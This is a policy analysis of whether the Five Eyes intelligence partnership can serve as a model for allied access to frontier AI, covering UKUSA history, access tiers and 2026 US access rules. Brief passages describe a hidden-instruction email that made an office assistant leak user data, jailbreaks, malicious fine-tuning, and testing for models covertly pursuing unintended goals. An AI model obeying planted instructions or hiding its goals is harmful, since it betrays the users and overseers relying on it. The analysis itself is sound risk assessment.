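# Five Eyes Intelligence Sharing as a Model for Tiered Allied Access to Frontier AI

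## The Five Eyes arrangement and why it is proposed as a model for AI access

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It rests on the UKUSA agreement, which Britain and the United States signed in March 1946 to share signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals). The smaller members receive far more intelligence than they could collect alone, and in return they follow common security rules and share what they collect. In 2026 the US government began restricting who abroad could use the most capable American AI models, and some analysts in allied countries cited the Five Eyes as grounds for better treatment. In their view, a small circle of trusted states could receive frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) without each building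 its own.

### From wartime codebreaking to the UKUSA agreement

In February 1941, ten months before the United States entered the Second World War, a group of Americans secretly visited Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. BBC's *How the UK and US intelligence relationship grew* treats that visit as the start of the relationship. The British revealed that they had broken the German Enigma cipher, and the Americans disclosed their success against the Japanese Purple cipher. On 17 May 1943 the two sides put their cooperation in writing in the British–US Communication Intelligence Agreement, or BRUSA. It covered the US War Department and the Government Code and Cypher School, the forerunner of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. There was not yet a single allied system, and the US Army and Navy each dealt separately with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according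 to *UKUSA Agreement Release*, the US National Security Agency (NSA)'s introduction to the declassified papers.

A British and an American signals intelligence board signed the post-war agreement on 5 March 1946. The NSA was not a signatory because it did not exist until 1952. The agreement too was first called BRUSA. It was renamed UKUSA in 1954, according to an internal history quoted by Lux Ex Umbra (2008), a blog on Canadian signals intelligence, or in 1955, according to the NSA's statement for the seventy-fifth anniversary.

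Only two states signed in 1946, and the group took another ten years to reach five members. NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) dates the extension to Canada to 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand to 1956. A conference in Melbourne in September 1953 had prepared for full Australian participation. Over the same decade, officials drafted and revised the appendices that set out how the partners would work together. In UKUSA usage, members of the inner group are "second parties", and states that cooperate on narrower terms, as Norway has since 1952, are "third parties".

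The Five Eyes partners had worked together through a world war before they wrote most of the rules, and each newcomer already had people who did signals intelligence work. A similar group for sharing access to frontier AI would have to start from a much shorter record of cooperation.

One agency in each member country handles the signals intelligence relationship. The last column of the table shows which bodies signed a joint public statement on AI and cyber security in June 2026.

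| State | Signals intelligence agency | Entry into UKUSA | Signatory of the June 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Security Agency (NSA) | 1946 | NSA; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| United Kingdom | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | 1946 | National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ |
| Canada | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) | 1948 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of CSE |
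| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | 1956 | Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of ASD |
| New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | 1956 | National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCSB |

### The agreement and the label

"Five Eyes" began as shorthand for a marking on secret documents, "AUS/CAN/NZ/UK/US EYES ONLY", which limited their circulation to the five governments. People now use it for almost any meeting of the same five states. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (June 2026) is fairly close to the original sense, since five of its six signatories belong to signals intelligence agencies and the sixth is the American civilian cyber agency. The statement urges company boards to prepare for AI-assisted attacks within months, but it does not offer models to anyone.

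The annual meeting of interior and security ministers is further removed from the UKUSA exchange, which these ministers do not run. At the closing press conference of the August 2026 meeting in Sydney, the Australian host, Tony Burke, spoke of his counterparts from "the Five Eyes countries" (Burke, 2026, *Transcript*). The communiqué, reproduced in the Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), uses "Five Countries" instead. It also contains the nearest thing to a collective Five Eyes position on AI access, a commitment to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models". It does not specify a model, developer or date for this commitment. The commitment is evidence that the five governments want access, but it gives them no right to it comparable with what a signals intelligence agency has under UKUSA.

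### Weights, inference and control

A frontier AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training determines. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Running it to answer requests is called inference. Every request uses computing power, so a state that never trains a model still needs data centres, its own or someone else's, to use one.

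With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers usually send requests over a network to the developer or a cloud company. The developer can therefore cut off a customer at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them independently. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a study of Australia's position, describes an intermediate case in which a developer physically transfers closed weights into a customer's classified facility. This gives the customer some protection against a sudden cut-off, but the copy becomes outdated, and each new version requires another transfer.

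### Where frontier models come from

According to Merchant, only the United States and China develop frontier AI, and every model at the true frontier is American, with Chinese models some months behind. In 2024 the two countries together released 73 cutting-edge models, while the rest of the world released 13. Computing power is similarly concentrated. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

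The field may be less closed than this. In June, unnamed officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Chinese and Japanese developers, with much cheaper models, had narrowed the gap with the American leaders faster than intelligence agencies expected. Japan is an American ally outside the Five Eyes, so if the officials are right, Five Eyes membership is a poor guide to which allies can build advanced models. But the remark came without measurements, and Merchant's later report still leaves Japan off the list.

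Most allies lack the capital, specialised chips and concentration of skilled people needed to build frontier models. Merchant cites one estimate that frontier development costs around US$500 billion. The most detailed Australian plan for home-built AI would spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years, less than a hundredth of that. France and Canada have each backed a national company, Mistral and Cohere, but Merchant finds both falling further behind and turning to services for businesses. Britain is in a stronger position than most, yet Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends that it aim to be the best of the rest, behind the United States and China. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the London defence institute RUSI, judges that Britain and Canada lack the scale to keep pace and should pool their efforts to put AI to use.

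How much privileged access matters depends on what a state wants the models for. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* accepts some reliance on American models and argues that performance counts most in national security work, such as finding malicious software, where a delay in getting the best model weakens defence. Chatham House expects Britain's overall gains from AI to depend more on physical and industrial limits than on the choice of model. If both are right, the case for giving close allies privileged access is much stronger for cyber defence than for office software.

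### How an intelligence pact became a model for AI

The Five Eyes became a template for sharing technology before anyone applied it to frontier AI. Breaking Defense's *Build A ‘Five Eyes’ For Military Tech Sharing* (2019) described a proposal to overhaul how the United States shares military technology with allies. Breaking Defense's *AI for Five Eyes* (2023) reported on a bill to make the Pentagon work more closely with the other four Five Eyes countries on AI, which Representatives Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, introduced in November 2023. Both proposals concerned defence cooperation between governments and barely covered commercial models.

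The British government made this comparison in April 2024, when it signed a memorandum with the United States on testing advanced models. Michelle Donelan, the minister who signed for Britain, told the Financial Times that the partnership was modelled on the one between GCHQ and the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *US and UK governments agree deal to collaborate on AI safety testing* (2024). The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists joint testing, exchange of research and staff, and shared access to models. That access covered two government testing bodies, but not the ministries, banks and hospitals that would want to use a model in their daily work.

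Belfield (2025) makes a more ambitious proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership with strict information security. He names Five Eyes sharing as a precedent.

In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* noted that the suspension reportedly covered the Five Eyes partners and Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute. Washington lifted the controls within weeks but, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), kept the power to withdraw access again.

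Allies' requests became more specific after that. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* urged Australia to cite its US alliance and Five Eyes partnership in Washington, and to offer sites for training American models. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, leaders at that month's G7 summit in France discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen states or companies access if they accepted American conditions on use and oversight.

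Others think allies should ask for more than access. Uppsala University (2026) published an argument for a multinational partnership that builds its own models. Members would be sure of access to those models and, unlike customers of American companies, would have a say in how the partnership develops, trains and controls them. The obstacle, which already stops single states, is that training a frontier model has until now required enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity in one place.

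### The bargain as four claims

The proposal to extend the Five Eyes model to AI access comes down to a bargain between a supplying state, in practice the United States, and a partner that wants to use its models. It makes four claims:

1. The supplier gives the partner deep access to its most capable models.
2. The partner accepts common security rules.
3. The partner contributes something of value to the supplier.
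4. The partner does not need a frontier model of its own.

Deep access would mean something close to capability parity, with allied users getting the same models, with the same functions and at the same time, as users in the supplying country. Merchant sets this as Australia's goal. A few exceptions would not ruin the analogy, because intelligence partners also withhold some things from one another. The analogy would fail if each new model needed separate permission, arrived well after American users had it, or could be withdrawn overnight on one official's order. A promise of access would also differ from the 1946 arrangement, in which state bodies exchanged material they held themselves, because private companies own the American models.

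For the security rules to work as they do in intelligence sharing, partners must be able to learn them in advance and gain access by meeting them. Current arrangements fall short because AI companies set their own access standards case by case, a practice RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* criticizes, and governments are only beginning to assert control. If a vetted user in an approved facility can still lose access to a model because of nationality alone, partners gain very little by complying.

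An ally's contribution counts if the supplier would have trouble replacing it. The UKUSA members divide the world among themselves. New Zealand, for instance, watches the western Pacific, and the United States would have trouble replacing some of its partners' coverage. Paying for a service creates a weaker tie, since any customer can pay. An AI partner would therefore have to offer something that American companies or agencies could not easily get elsewhere.

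The fourth claim has the least support in the precedent. Every second party runs its own signals intelligence agency and produces intelligence, so UKUSA shows that a small producer can belong to the inner circle alongside a very large one, but not that a state producing no intelligence can. For AI, the claim would hold if a partner that trains no frontier model could rely on foreign models for important work and fall back on a tolerable alternative, such as an open-weight model, if access stopped. It would fail if an interruption left essential work undone, or if the supplier reserved good terms for states that could credibly build a model themselves.

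Each of the four claims can be true or false independently, but the first three also need to support one another. In the intelligence partnership, the same agencies collect, share and guard the material, so a supplier that cuts off a partner also loses something. An AI arrangement would resemble the Five Eyes in this respect if partners' acceptance of the rules and contributions to the common effort made their access harder to withdraw. If the United States could get both from its partners and still end their access without losing anything itself, they would have little more than a supply contract with security vetting.

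## What intelligence partners share and what AI access could include

By default, Five Eyes members exchange raw intercepts, finished translations and the methods behind them. Access to an AI model can range from an ordinary subscription, which provides much less than this, to a share in building the next model, which provides nearly as much.

### The six operations in the 1946 agreement

The text of the UKUSA agreement remained secret for 64 years, until the file holding the British copy, The National Archives' *British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1946), opened to readers on 25 June 2010. The agreement is only seven pages long, and most of the working detail is in seven appendices. The National Archives' *Appendices to British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1946) lists their subjects, from security and codebreaking to the channels for sending material.

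The two signals intelligence boards agreed to exchange the products of six operations on foreign communications:

1. Collection of traffic, meaning the interception of messages.
2. Acquisition of communication documents and equipment, such as codebooks and cipher machines.
3. Traffic analysis, the study of networks, call signs and radio bearings to learn who is communicating and from where, without reading the messages.
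4. Cryptanalysis, the work of breaking codes and ciphers.
5. Decryption and translation of the messages.
6. Acquisition of information about foreign communication organisations, practices, procedures and equipment.

NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945) does not count the communications of the United States, the British Empire and the Commonwealth as foreign. The two sides approved this draft four months before signing. Associated Press' *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* called the pact a deal not to spy on one another, but the definition alone only keeps such communications out of the exchange.

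The six operations cover the whole production process, so a partner received material at every stage. Each side sent the other copies of all the raw traffic it collected, as promptly as possible, but did not have to reveal where or how it had obtained the traffic. The same standard applied to finished intelligence, which each side had to supply "without request and as a matter of routine", as quoted by the Associated Press. Because a partner had the original messages, it could check a translation or try a cipher that the other side had failed to break. A subscriber to an AI model gets only the finished answer and cannot repeat the work that produced it.

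The agreement had separate rules for withholding results and methods. Exchange of results was unrestricted unless one side asked to exclude something and the other agreed. Either side could withhold information about methods on its own authority when its "special interests" required it, but it had to notify the other side and describe the missing information well enough to make its significance clear. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a later revision, keeps both rules, along with a pledge to limit exceptions to "the absolute minimum".

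On paper, a partner always had the right to know roughly what it was not getting, but in practice the United States often blocked the flow of information to Commonwealth countries. Foreign buyers of AI services usually lack even that formal right. Merchant points out that a developer can decline to offer its most capable models in a given market.

The boards also promised not to pass intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other side consented in that case. Much of the demand for frontier models is commercial, and the parity Merchant seeks for Australia includes release dates and prices for its businesses. UKUSA offers no precedent for that kind of commercial access.

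### Sharing methods as well as results

Appendix B, printed in full in NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), set out how the partners would share their codebreaking methods. Each side had to tell the other which foreign systems it was working on, roughly how many people it had assigned to each phase, and how far they had got. It also had to describe its techniques in detail as it developed them. Translators had to print a doubtful foreign term beside its English translation until the two sides agreed on an equivalent.

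The partners also shared equipment. Each side had to explain the files, devices and machines it used and, on request, try to provide copies. It could give, lend, sell or rent them to the other side, which might owe royalties. These provisions are the closest thing in the 1946 papers to handing over the weights of an AI model. They show that partners who shared this deeply could still charge each other and set separate terms for each machine.

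The partners shared methods as well as results, so each became better at doing the work itself. The mid-1950s revision made this an explicit aim, under which the two agencies were to get the greatest advantage from their combined staff and facilities and keep each other informed of current and planned work. Access to an AI model's answers gives a partner no comparable help in building models, and developers have strong commercial reasons to keep it that way.

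### The Technical Cooperation Program

The same five states share defence technology through a separate body, The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP). It grew out of a 1957 declaration by the American president and the British prime minister, who wrote that "the concept of national self sufficiency is now out of date". Canada joined almost immediately, Australia in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969.

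A senior official from each country oversees the programme. Below them, subject groups cover fields such as aerospace, electronic warfare, and chemical, biological and radiological defence. There were eleven groups in 2009. Each group has standing technical panels that set up joint projects. It can also form an action group to solve one urgent problem, then disband the action group when the work is complete. The programme does not cover intelligence.

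For joint AI research, TTCP is in some ways a closer precedent than UKUSA because it covers technology still under development. An AI panel could, for instance, run a shared project on testing models for military use without any state opening all its work to the others. But TTCP has no equivalent of the 1946 rule that partners share everything unless someone excludes it. Its members choose projects one at a time, and governments can contribute only what they control, which does not include the leading AI companies' training methods. The cooperation also needs steady funding. Face-to-face meetings fell sharply when the United States and Australia cut defence spending in the early 2010s.

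### A ladder of AI access

How much of a model an outsider can see and change is one way to measure access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three levels, which they take from earlier research:

- **Black-box access:** the user sends requests and sees the answers, with basic documentation but no view of the model's inner workings.
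- **Grey-box access:** the user also gets part of the inside. This can include the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or the ability to fine-tune it, meaning to train it further on the user's own data.
- **White-box access:** the user gets the weights, the architecture, the training data and the developer's internal documents, including the reasons for design choices.

Their paper came out of workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists, and Google supported the project. It covers independent evaluators of closed models and leaves out government regulators. The levels can still describe an allied government's access, because they depend on what someone can see and change, not on who they are. But they do not measure how useful the access is, how long it lasts or how much of it there is, so the table sets them beside a ladder of five practical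 arrangements.

| Arrangement | Level | What the partner can do | What the supplier can switch off | What could leak | How fast the access loses value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Black-box, sometimes grey-box | Send requests and build products, within the supplier's usage rules | The whole service, one account or one feature, at once | Abilities that a rival copies by collecting answers; login credentials | Slowly while the supplier keeps providing new versions; completely on the day it stops |
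| Managed access | Usually black-box | Use a restricted model for approved work, often with some safeguards relaxed | The same, plus membership of the programme | The same, but a stolen login gives a thief more dangerous abilities | Quickly, since the head start ends when others get a similar model |
| Pre-release testing | Any of the three | Look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but not use the model in daily work | Access to the next model, and the depth and length of each test | Details of an unreleased model; its internals, if the test goes that deep | With each new version, which needs fresh tests |
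| Weights on the partner's classified servers | White-box if the partner can inspect the files | Run the model on secret material without sending requests abroad | Updates and support; also the service, if the supplier or its cloud company runs the servers | The weights, which a thief could then run indefinitely | With each release the partner does not receive |
| Shared training methods or joint development | White-box | Learn how to build and change models, and influence their design | Further cooperation, staff and computing power, but not what people have already learned | Enough know-how for someone else to build a similar model | Most slowly, although methods also go out of date |

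The three levels are not enough on their own to distinguish public service from managed access. A vetted organisation may see no more of a model's inner workings than any other customer, yet have a far more capable tool. Anthropic initially offered its Mythos Preview model only through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users of its Daybreak initiative. Merchant takes these as signs that unrestricted access to the best models is ending. A ministry trying to find flaws in its own software would benefit more from admission to such a programme than from seeing a model's weights.

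In pre-release testing, by contrast, a government body may examine in depth a model that the rest of the government cannot use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Evaluators generally try to establish whether a model could help someone make weapons or automate cyberattacks, whether it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, and whether its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to break them. Black-box tests can reveal much of this, but testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and without knowing the model's design they may misjudge why it gave a particular answer.

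Nobody has settled how much access a proper test needs. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "sufficient access". The code does not define that term, whereas the 1946 partners set out far more exactly what they owed each other.

Moving a model's weights onto a partner's servers does not necessarily change what the partner can see. If the supplier installs a sealed system and keeps the administrator rights, the partner's analysts could still have only black-box access. A local copy of the weights also protects the partner from a sudden cut-off only to the extent that the partner controls the machines. Australia expects to open a A$2 billion cloud for Top Secret material in 2027, and the American company Amazon Web Services will run it. Merchant warns that the US government could direct American cloud companies to restrict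 computing capacity that is already in Australia. Australian law and the contracts would give the Australian government grounds to resist, but it might not succeed.

Even the lowest level of access carries a risk of leaks. In distillation, which requires only black-box access, a rival sends a model huge numbers of requests and trains a copycat on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models. Leaks are harder to undo at higher levels of access. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. The case is good evidence that an owner cannot get a leaked model back, but weak evidence that an allied government would lose one, because the researchers were not working under anything like the rules of a classified facility.

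Hurel and colleagues treat stolen know-how as a separate danger. They call it capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model without taking a copy. Joint development would expose this knowledge. To limit such risks, they recommend familiar security principles, such as giving each evaluator the least access the work requires and ending it after a set time. The 1946 partners also restricted intelligence to individuals who needed it for their duties, but they applied that rule inside each government. Between the two agencies, the default was to share everything. AI developers generally withhold access by default, so each higher tier of access is an exception that somebody has to request and justify.

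### Copying a report and running a model

Once an analyst has translated an intercepted message, sharing it with a partner country takes almost no extra work and leaves the first country with its own copy. The routine sharing in the 1946 appendices depended on this.

Inference is different because each request occupies chips that could have served someone else. Merchant expects growing shortages to push companies towards their largest and most profitable markets, especially when they release models that need a lot of computing power. American companies may also face pressure to serve customers at home first. Many newer models make the problem worse because they improve their answers by doing more computation on each request. An ally could therefore have full permission to use a model and still have to wait, or get too little capacity to use it across its whole government.

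Signals intelligence also depended on scarce resources, chiefly skilled people and machines. The partners saved effort by comparing their work and removing unwanted duplication. Removing duplication does not solve the allocation problem in AI, where two allies may need the same chips at the same moment. An agreement on AI access would have to specify how much capacity each partner gets and whose requests come first in a shortage, which the UKUSA exchange clauses could leave out.

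The difference is smaller when a partner runs the weights on its own servers. Copying the weights costs the supplier little more than copying a report, and the partner pays for the electricity and chips. The partner is still not independent, since even Australian-owned facilities would rely on American-designed chips, as Merchant notes.

### Reading a report and using a model

An intelligence report can influence an action, but people have to carry the action out. The 1946 partners restricted how forces could act on intercepts in order to protect the source. Under the security appendix in NSA's release, forces that wanted to attack a target revealed by intercepts had to send reconnaissance first where practicable, or use some other deception, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. A report contained facts about particular people or units, and its producer could usually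 foresee what a reader might do with them.

A model has no such fixed content. The same ability to find weaknesses in software helps a defender repair them and an attacker break in. Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool to automate reconnaissance, credential theft and network penetration in a campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations. A supplier that shares such a tool with an ally has to consider what the ally's staff, contractors or intruders might do with it. The supplier can watch for misuse and intervene if the model runs on its own servers, but it may see nothing if the model runs on a partner's classified servers, because that arrangement is meant to keep the partner's secrets inside.

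Deeper access also lets users change what a model will do. Hurel and colleagues cite WormGPT, a tool for criminals whose maker claimed to have fine-tuned an open-weight model on data about malware. They distinguish such manipulation from a jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get around the safeguards. Manipulation changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards, while a jailbreak's effect ends with the session.

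The partner also takes a risk. In early 2025 researchers discovered that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak a user's private data by sending the user an email with hidden instructions. A bad intelligence report can mislead an official, but an AI model could also leak the official's files. Allied governments would need to test how a model behaves in their own systems as well as trust the country that supplied it.

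This makes the UKUSA rule of unrestricted exchange hard to transfer. Merchant asks for Australian government access to be free of "unreasonable" restrictions on use, which implies that some restrictions are reasonable. Suppliers and partners would have to agree on which ones. The supplier may insist on approving each purpose separately for the most capable cyber models.

### Old intelligence and old models

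If the exchange stopped, a partner would still have the messages, translations and technical notes it had already received. Some of that material might even become more valuable, for example if codebreakers later broke the cipher used in an intercepted message.

Some intelligence loses its value quickly. A report on a ship's position may be useless by the next day, and the 1946 partners normally sent codebreaking material by radio unless slower delivery was clearly good enough. But a newer report does not make an older one less accurate about the date it covers.

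The value of a held model depends much more on what others have. Merchant calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset". A copy that translates documents well this year will translate them just as well next year, so an old model may be adequate for such work. In cyber defence, how the copy compares with an attacker's model matters more. If Chinese models stay only months behind the American frontier, they would soon catch up with a copy that received no updates, and the partner would lose the advantage it wanted from the model. How long a held copy stays useful after a cut-off therefore depends on the task and on how soon the partner's adversaries get better models.

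Knowledge of training methods stays useful over time, much as an intelligence archive does, because staff who have learned to build one model can apply much of what they know to the next. But they need enough computing power to do so. When Britain and the United States exchanged codebreaking methods in 1946, their agencies already had the people and machines to use them, whereas most allies that might learn how to train a frontier model could not afford to train one.

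## Whether governments or companies can promise access

The two boards that signed the UKUSA agreement could keep its promises by giving orders to their own staff. The US government can stop an American AI company from serving foreigners, but because it does not run the company, it cannot send an ally a model as the NSA sends an intercept. The company can offer the model but cannot guarantee that the government will allow delivery. An ally therefore needs the company to promise supply and the US government to promise not to obstruct it.

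The 1946 UKUSA agreement was secret, so no court could have enforced it. Each agency could instead protect itself by withholding material the other wanted. An AI agreement could also work without legal force, provided whoever promises access can deliver it and would lose something by breaking the promise.

### Who decides what

A model's developer is the first to decide whether to release it, in which countries, at what price and for which uses. Merchant warns that companies could tighten their usage policies or raise prices once customers depend on them. Anthropic first opened its Mythos Preview model to the US government and a handful of mostly American firms, and admitted Australian organisations only in later rounds. On 2 June 2026 it announced that it was expanding access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

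The US government can then narrow those choices through export controls or informal pressure on a company. RUSI sees decisions about who may use these models moving quietly from open politics into national security. A cloud company may also have a say because it controls the servers the model runs on.

An allied government controls much less. It can decide which foreign models its own departments may use, approve or refuse data centres on its territory, and restrict who sees its secrets. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* points out that AUSTEO, the Australian marking for material that only Australians may see, can protect a secret but does not determine who controls a model that works with it or a capability built from it.

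### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed the main American document on early access on 2 June. Section 3 of The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework:

1. A developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities pass a set threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
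2. The developer may give the federal government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select those trusted partners, who receive the model early to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, although Breaking Defense (2026) describes them as a period before publication. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have a model before everyone else. An allied bank that became a trusted partner could therefore get a model up to 30 days after the US government, while one left off the list might wait much longer. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, and Trump abandoned it in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government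 access to frontier models*.

Developers have little say over which models qualify. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says a company has limited means of challenging the NSA's finding because the record is classified and there is no defined standard. An ally has even less information. It cannot know in advance whether the next model will go through the government's review, so it cannot plan around the delay.

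The order does not mention any allied state. The closest it comes to a duty to provide access is an instruction to the Secretary of Homeland Security to "facilitate access" to cyber security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The intended users are American: federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. The text does not prevent an allied body from becoming a trusted partner, but Mondaq notes that there are no criteria for choosing one, so an ally cannot know what requirements it would have to meet.

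The order also limits what anyone can claim under it. Section 3 does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, and Section 5 rules out "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. The Section 5 disclaimer is routine in American executive orders and applies to American companies as much as to allies. A later president could also revoke the order.

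### The unpublished framework

Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. The government did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes its contents from press reports and people familiar with the discussions. The framework reportedly covers closed-weight models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one of Nolan's sources said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Companies are to submit models nearly ready for launch. The government will hold them in high-security environments and log all access, and even the developer's employees may be limited in using them during the review. If employees are restricted, allied testers would probably have to wait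 until the review ended.

The list of trusted partners is also secret, and critics told Nolan that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In a fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House denies being in the business of "picking winners and losers". But choosing who receives a powerful cyber tool first favours some organisations over others, even if the reasons are good. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. One unknown that Conner listed that day in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

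The UKUSA agreement behind Five Eyes was secret too, but its members had the text. Under the American framework, the companies know at least some of the rules, while an ally may have to learn them from a supplier or the press.

### How voluntary the framework is

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The order's ban on compulsory licensing is evidence against that view, but the government's conduct since June supports it. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the federal government had vetted. The export controls on Anthropic's models two weeks earlier were compulsory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables,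 and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that some people claim Anthropic triggered them by sharing powerful versions with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

In September the US Office of the National Cyber Director informally asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites Politico for the story, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

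Anthropic appears to have complied. AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible. The Greek news site enikos.gr quoted the announcement in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. AISI had not lost all early access, as it had tested another leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

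In October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request and that companies could again show AISI their models before release. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If the report is right, the change removed an obstacle but did not require any company to supply a model, so AISI's tests still depend on the developers' consent, as they always have.

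### What the existing documents promise

The table sets out what an ally can claim under each of the documents that officials and analysts cite in discussions of AI access.

| Document | What it offers | Who owes it | Does it give an ally a right to a model? | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | A voluntary route to early access for the US government and chosen partners | Nobody owes an ally anything | No; the order rules out enforceable rights | An ally has no claim |
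| Technology prosperity deals | Broad cooperation on technology | The two governments | No | No known remedy for lost model access; the United States can suspend the British deal over trade |
| Five Country communiqué, August 2026 | Work with industry, including on "timely access" | The five governments together | No | No stated consequence |
| Joint warning, June 2026 | Advice on cyber security | Nobody; it is advice | No | Does not arise |
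| Britain's memoranda with three AI companies | Use of the companies' AI within government | Each company | A stated intention, normally without legal force | Loss of goodwill and perhaps of later contracts |
| Australia's memorandum with Anthropic | Work on safety, economic data and infrastructure forecasts | Anthropic and the Australian government | No promise of model access | The same |

### Promises between governments

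A technology prosperity deal is a framework for cooperation on new technologies between the United States and another government. Merchant lists deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, all built on the same template. Australia and the United States agreed in October 2025 to develop one, alongside a critical minerals framework, but had not completed the deal by August 2026.

The British deal shows how weak such a promise can be. According to Merchant, the two governments made the deal contingent on progress in unrelated trade matters, which lets the United States suspend it as a punishment. An unrelated trade dispute could then delay cooperation on AI, even if Britain had kept all its promises on AI. For this reason, she wants Australia's deal to stand alone.

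The newest deal has a broader agenda but is no firmer on access. In October 2026 the United States and Finland signed a memorandum with ten priorities, from semiconductors to shipbuilding. One is an "open and secure super intelligence stack", according to AiSeek's *US and Finland sign Technology Prosperity Deal spanning 10 named technology priorities* (2026), a summary on a news-tracking site. A "stack" means the layers of technology behind AI, from chips to applications, and a pledge to cooperate on them is much less specific than a pledge to supply a particular model. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States, Britain, Australia and seven other states signed on 15 November, is similarly unspecific about access. It covers AI supply-chain security and sets up working groups on subjects such as AI adoption. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)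 mentions no commitment on model access.

The communiqué of the August 2026 ministerial meeting comes closer to promising access, with its pledge on "timely access to frontier models". In the text published by the Department of Home Affairs, the pledge is one part of a commitment to "deepen collaboration with industry". The wording could mean access for government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure or both.

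The stated purpose, to "support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security", closely resembles that of the American order, which offers trusted partners early access to "promote secure innovation" and to strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure. The ministers' sentence therefore seems to build on existing American policy, and an American minister could have accepted it without agreeing to change anything. However, it replaces "early" access with "timely" access, which leaves room for disagreement. AISI might consider access timely only if it came before release, while the American government could consider it timely after an American review.

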